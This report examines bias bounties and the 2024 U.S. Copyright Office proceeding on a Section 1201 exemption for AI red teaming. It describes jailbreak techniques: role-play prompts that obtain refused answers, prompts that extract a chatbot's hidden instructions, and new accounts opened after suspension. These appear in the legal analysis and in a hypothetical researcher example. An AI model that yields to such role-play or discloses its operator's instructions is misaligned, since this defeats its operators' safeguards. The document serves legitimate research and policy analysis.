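Twitter's team found the scoring rules the hardest part to write. Kyra Yee, one of its engineers, told Tech Brew that security bounties were "pretty black-and-white" because a hacker either gets in or does not, whereas people disagree about what is harmful or fair. The team's rubric gave points for the type of harm, the damage it did and the number of people affected. Entrants could earn more points by explaining why a bias would hurt a community, or by covering more than one marginalised group.

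The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation that studies harm from AI, praised much of this but objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, said that very small groups often suffer the worst harm and that the rule would discourage research on bias against transgender people, for example. The four judges also disagreed among themselves. Members of Twitter's team favoured some entries that were not going to win, so they added honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low under the rubric.

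Morgan Reed, president of the trade association ACT | The App Association, made the broader objection at an April 2024 hearing on a copyright exemption for AI research. According to the transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), he considered bias testing important but doubted that more bias bounties would always be better. A security tester can say whether he gained control of a machine, but a bias tester has to judge whether a result is what a person of a particular culture would expect, which varies from place to place. Reed worried that prizes would turn this judgement into a game.

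Elazari, who spoke just before him, treated the same variety as a reason to admit more people. She said research into bias and discrimination depends on testers with diverse backgrounds, and that programmes open only to a selected few exclude them. Twitter had drawn a similar lesson from its own contest.

Both of them have a point, but they were talking about different stages of a bounty. Varied testers will notice more kinds of harm, as the entries on Arabic script and wheelchairs suggest. But the judges decide which harms deserve a prize, and Twitter's four judges all came from AI or information security. Reed's contrast is also too sharp, because security bounties pay more for serious flaws, and deciding how serious a flaw is takes judgement too. Some audits also have a fairly clear result. If two invented job seekers differ only in gender and the site consistently ranks one higher, the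 difference is measurable. People can still argue about whether it is unfair or illegal, so a company that wants to run a bias bounty has to publish its definition of harm first.

### Later bounties and who could enter them

Researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League examined the idea in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a study based on published work, interviews with leading practitioners and a review of existing programmes. They found that companies were already extending bounties beyond security. Google and Facebook paid for reports of data abuse, and the games company Rockstar accepted reports of errors in its algorithms for catching cheats. But no best practices had emerged, and a bounty achieved little unless the company had staff who could assess the reports and act on them.

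Like Elazari, the researchers worried that platforms favour the companies that pay them, for instance when deciding whether to make a report public. This is awkward for her proposal, because she wanted a market "free from capture and corporate corruption" but relied on similar platforms to spread it. The researchers also agreed with her that outside testers badly needed more protection. The League's summary of the study does not mention her, although she later discussed the study with one of the researchers at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center seminar.

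Several organisations have run or planned bias bounties since Twitter's. According to OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation observatory, Bias Buccaneers involved Microsoft, Twitter, Splunk and Oracle in its first contest and hoped to hold at least two more in 2023. Humane Intelligence announced a series of ten with support from Google.org and offered $10,000 in prizes for the first. Entrants had to build a model that predicted whether a prompt would draw a factual, biased or misleading answer from a language model. This work is useful but differs considerably from Elazari's plan, in which people report faults in a company's live product and the company repairs them.

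The US Defense Department ran a bounty for AI bias that ended in February 2024. At the hearing two months later, a Copyright Office lawyer mentioned it and asked why researchers could not rely on such programmes. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, answered that companies chose who could take part and that many leading researchers had applied without success. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, added that the programmes restricted which methods people could use and what they could disclose. He also said that an online shop may license a model and build it into its own service, where it may behave differently. The shop may have no bounty, and the model's developer can't easily fill that gap.

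Elazari told the hearing that she had once received a bounty for this kind of work, but did not say who had paid it. She still called the existing programmes "very, very, very limited" and objected that they admitted only a few people. Six years earlier she had suggested invitation-only programmes as a way to start the market, but by 2024 she was asking the Copyright Office for protection that would not depend on an invitation.

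## The attempt to win a copyright exemption for AI red teaming

Elazari wanted an exemption from Section 1201 for people who test AI systems. Many of them do AI red teaming, deliberately attacking a system to find security flaws or harmful behaviour. The existing exemption for security research may have covered them when they looked for security flaws, but it was much less clear that it covered AI trustworthiness research, which tests for other harms such as bias, discrimination and unreliability. The Justice Department acknowledged this gap in an April 2024 letter to the Copyright Office and recommended an exemption for research on harmful outputs.

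### How researchers ask for an exemption

Every three years, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects written arguments from both sides, holds hearings and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress. The Register must also consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency behind the 2015 survey of security researchers. Supporters of an exemption have to show that Section 1201 hinders lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within the next three years. Showing that the research is valuable is not enough, and the AI proposal failed because its supporters did not show that Section 1201 itself was the obstacle.

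The proposal began with a 2023 petition from Jonathan Weiss. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Weiss wanted to let researchers bypass technical locks on generative AI models to study their biases. He suggested no legal wording. The Hacking Policy Council supplied some and widened the request to cover all AI systems and research into "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". Its version would require researchers to avoid harming anyone and to use their findings mainly to make the system more trustworthy. HackerOne, OpenPolicy, the security company Cranium AI and a group of academics also supported an exemption.

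The Council modelled its text on the security research exemption and kept its permission requirement. Researchers could test a device they had lawfully acquired, but they needed the operator's permission to test anyone else's computer. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on their developers' computers, so the exemption would not have helped a researcher whom the developer had refused. In a letter to the Register, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), NTIA recommended dropping the requirement. The Register had serious reservations because this would let people bypass locks on servers they had no right to use, at the owner's expense.

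### The two safe harbors proposed by Longpre and colleagues

Some of the academics also appealed to AI companies directly. In their March 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary commitments, one against lawsuits and one against account suspensions. They cited Elazari's article on algorithmic bug bounties and her work on bounty contracts, and thanked her and Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council for their comments.

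The companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research that the group wanted to protect, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Several developers had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to an account. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

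Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would make much the same promises as GitHub. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep them confidential for about 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. Unlike most security policies, this safe harbor would cover any behaviour of the AI system, including output that the company's usage policy forbids. Longpre and colleagues also insisted that the company should not be the only judge of good faith.

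The technical safe harbor addresses the problem that a company can end a project by closing the researcher's account, without going to court. Elazari's bounty clauses concerned lawsuits and prosecution and largely did not cover this. The group suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them access through keys that the company could trace. Alternatively, the company could run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Both approaches require someone to tell researchers apart from people who want to misuse the system. The group thought this was manageable but had not tested it.

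Their evidence came largely from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they withheld details of most suspensions to protect the people involved. They acknowledged that this left out researchers who had never started. The paper is therefore good evidence that companies suspended researchers, but it doesn't show how often.

### Elazari's testimony

Elazari spoke for OpenPolicy at the online hearing on 17 April 2024. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's transcript, one of the office's lawyers asked whether the industry could regulate itself. Elazari introduced herself as a co-founder of disclose.io and said it was "very much unrealistic" to expect private companies to offer such permissions widely, even for security research. She said CISA had promoted disclose.io and federal agencies required this kind of framework, but "we still don't have broad adoption of that contractual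 language". Where companies had adopted it, she added, it focused on security.

This was a considerable change from 2018, when she had offered contracts as an alternative to waiting for legal reform. Now she was asking for reform because, she said, the contracts had not spread, though she gave no figures. She had an interest in saying so, since the failure of voluntary measures strengthened the case for an exemption. But the admission is more credible because it was about the limits of a project she had helped to create.

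An exemption would have covered research on the systems of companies that had never published a safe harbor, which no contract can do, but it would have removed much less legal risk. A company can address the CFAA, the DMCA and its own terms in one document, whereas the Librarian of Congress can lift only the Section 1201 ban. Elazari's argument shows why contracts were not enough, but an exemption could not have replaced them.

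Elazari wanted the exemption to cover all AI because policymakers were already defining the term broadly and non-generative systems could also produce harmful results. Longpre gave the example of facial recognition, which is not generative but can be biased. Elazari also wanted the exemption to cover more than security research, and cited the sock-puppet audits in the *Sandvig* case, which a website could stop by suspending the accounts.

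The security exemption applies only to people who bypass a digital lock "solely" for good-faith research, and OpenPolicy wanted to leave that word out of the AI version. Elazari said it was unclear whether a researcher who received a bounty, worked for a commercial testing company or held a grant was acting "solely" for research. The Copyright Office had rejected a similar request in 2021 for lack of evidence that the word deterred anyone, and its lawyer asked Elazari for such evidence. She described kinds of paid work that might fall outside the exemption, but did not identify a project that anyone had abandoned because of the word. She said an exemption would still be very useful even if it kept the word.

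Geiger had kept "solely" in the Council's draft. He recalled the Office's 2021 explanation that publishing a paper or being paid as an employee did not disqualify a researcher, and he was satisfied with that. Later in the hearing, Morgan Reed of ACT | The App Association asked whether a company could test a competitor's model for bias and then use what it learned to train its own. Geiger answered that this would probably not be "solely" research. Elazari's change might have reassured paid testers, but it would have made it harder for Geiger to give that answer.

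The lawyers also asked whether to wait three years, since the Office was still studying AI and copyright. Elazari said there were open questions about whether copyright protected AI material, but not about whether testing AI was useful. The White House and several agencies had already endorsed red teaming, and a New York law required outside audits of certain systems. She thought it made little sense to ask researchers for their findings while leaving them at legal risk.

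### The objections and the replies

Steven Englund, who represented the film, music, news and video game industries, said that because AI was now in almost everything, an exemption for all AI could let people break the locks on games or bypass the log-ins of Spotify and Netflix. Michael Ayers, who represented the body that licenses copy protection for Blu-ray discs, asked whether the exemption would cover someone testing a player that uses AI to sharpen old films, to see if it treated faces of different races differently. Geiger said that this was exactly the sort of research he had in mind. He added that the security exemption already covered computer programs in general, so the new one would be narrower.

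Geiger's comparison was fair, but the Register wanted examples. She found none in which Section 1201 had obstructed research on non-generative AI, and she limited her analysis to generative systems that companies offer as online services. Elazari's request to cover all AI failed at this stage. The Register accepted that the research could address many harms besides bias, and she thought it was probably fair use, which copyright law allows without the owner's permission.

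David Taylor, who represented the DVD licensing body, objected that the record contained little evidence. He said security researchers had returned to the Office several times with concrete cases before they won their exemption, while the AI researchers had brought hypothetical ones. Longpre replied that his laboratory at MIT had considered evaluating a company's AI systems and emailed the company, but received no answer and worried about liability. Some of his co-authors had lost their Midjourney accounts and the money they had paid for them. More than 350 people had signed an open letter calling for protection. In a letter that August, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that the number of signatures showed that researchers were very likely being deterred.

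The Register went through the published studies one by one. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts to defeat its safeguards led to suspension. The team still ran a smaller experiment on Ernie and tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Midjourney had banned an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. Neither study showed that Section 1201 had stopped anyone.

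This test is hard to meet, because people who abandon a project leave little evidence and may not know which law worried them. The Register wanted at least one concrete project that Section 1201 had deterred, though she did not insist on a lawsuit or a threatening letter. Longpre had described a more general fear of liability. The supporters had more than 350 signatories to ask and could have looked harder for a clear case.

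Reed agreed that bias testing was important but thought the Copyright Office was the wrong place to deal with it. Other agencies were working on AI, and he offered to help researchers contact companies. Elazari answered that the Office had considered the security exemption through the same process. Geiger correctly said that researchers had nowhere else to go for an exemption from Section 1201. He and Longpre also thought it impractical for thousands of researchers to negotiate with every company, especially when companies did not answer their email.

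The objection about terms of service was the most damaging. Englund had searched the open letter for any mention of Section 1201 and found only complaints about terms of service, which the Office has no power to waive. Longpre said the letter was written for a broad community and mentioned legal reprisals without naming statutes. Geiger said the Council had never asked for immunity from contracts or suspensions, only from Section 1201. That kept the request within the Office's powers, but it also meant the exemption would not solve researchers' most immediate problem. The Register agreed with Englund and quoted Longpre and colleagues' statement that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions.

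### A refusal that helped researchers

In October 2024 the Register recommended refusing the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced that the Librarian had adopted all her recommendations. But the supporters had also asked the Office to state clearly if Section 1201 did not apply to their methods, and the Register largely did.

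Section 1201 protects a lock only if people normally need to supply some information, or apply some process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work behind it. The Register applied this test to three common techniques:

- **Opening a new account after a suspension.** A password system is a typical access lock, but someone who logs in with a valid password has not bypassed it. Most district courts that have considered the question agree, even if the person had no permission to use the password.
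- **Getting around rate limits.** These limits stop users from sending too many requests in a short time. They require users to hold back, not to supply anything, so they are not access locks in the legal sense. Researchers who space out their requests are arguably complying with the limit.
- **Using jailbreak prompts.** These are inputs worded to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give, for example by hiding a question inside a role-play. The system appears to process them like any other prompt, and countless ordinary prompts pass the same safeguards.

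NTIA had reached the same conclusion about new accounts and rate limits. It warned that the opposite view could make anyone who opened a new account after a suspension liable under Section 1201. But it supported the exemption because it thought that some jailbreaks did break a lock, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal its operator's hidden instructions. The Register disagreed that such jailbreaks break a lock, so a researcher who extracts hidden instructions can cite the Register's opinion in their defense, though NTIA's could be cited against them.

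To win the exemption, supporters had to argue that their own methods might break the law, and Geiger did argue this about some jailbreak prompts. Losing that argument had advantages, because an exemption would have come with conditions and expired after three years, whereas a finding that the law does not apply has no expiry date. The Register also worried that an exemption would imply that similar conduct outside its terms was illegal.

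However, the finding is an official opinion based on limited evidence, and a court could disagree. The Register wrote that Section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply, and added that she was not approving the conduct. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, went further in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, writing that the techniques "do not violate" Section 1201. Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, said more cautiously that researchers who used only these techniques "may not be liable" and might have grounds to reject a threat.

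### What happens to a researcher whose account is suspended

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives men and women different salary advice. She opens an account and sends pairs of questions that differ only in the first name. When the chatbot refuses to suggest a figure, she asks again as part of a role-play and gets an answer. The company suspends her for breaking its terms. She then opens a second account with a different email address and payment card, finishes the test and publishes the results.

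| Risk to the researcher | Position after the 2024 ruling | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 claim | Unlikely to succeed, in the Register's view | Waive the claim |
| CFAA claim | Unchanged | Authorize the research in advance |
| Breach of contract | Unchanged | Waive the conflicting terms |
| Loss of the second account | Unchanged | Offer a technical safe harbor |

The CFAA risk is hard to assess. *Sandvig v. Barr* helps her on the breach of terms. But a suspension also signals to her personally that she should stay away, much like a cease-and-desist letter, and the judge left open what effect those letters have. The Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research may not help her, because she was testing for bias. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose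 AI flaws.

The exemption would not have changed the last three rows of the table. The Hacking Policy Council's draft would not have applied to her at all, because she was using the company's computers without its permission. The commitments Longpre and colleagues proposed would have addressed all four risks, but only if the company had made them before she began.

### Commercial interests and the next attempt

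Michelle Sahar, not Elazari, signed OpenPolicy's August 2024 paper on red teaming, so it is better evidence of the company's position than of Elazari's. Some of OpenPolicy's partners sell AI testing and would benefit from rules that protect or require it. Elazari's proposal to drop "solely" would also have helped commercial testers. This doesn't make her arguments wrong, and she mentioned paid testing openly at the hearing, but her position there was not purely academic.

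Cohen of HackerOne, which also sells AI testing, told the hearing that the company wanted protection because its researchers might test a customer's product for bias and find a fault in the underlying model, which belongs to another company. The customer's permission does not cover that model, and there was some concern about whether to report such faults.

HackerOne has since produced a standard safe harbor for AI research. It addresses Elazari's complaint that existing contracts focused on security, but it still depends on voluntary adoption by companies, which she called unrealistic in 2024.

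The next round of exemptions is due in 2027. The Register invited supporters to return if they could show that Section 1201 itself hindered AI research, and suggested that Congress might also want to act. A stronger case would probably involve real encryption, because the Center for Cybersecurity Policy believes Section 1201 still forbids researchers to break it when they test AI for anything other than security. The Blu-ray player that Ayers raised as an objection would be a good example, because its owner acquired it lawfully, no company can stop the test by suspending an account, and a researcher might have to break encryption to run the test.
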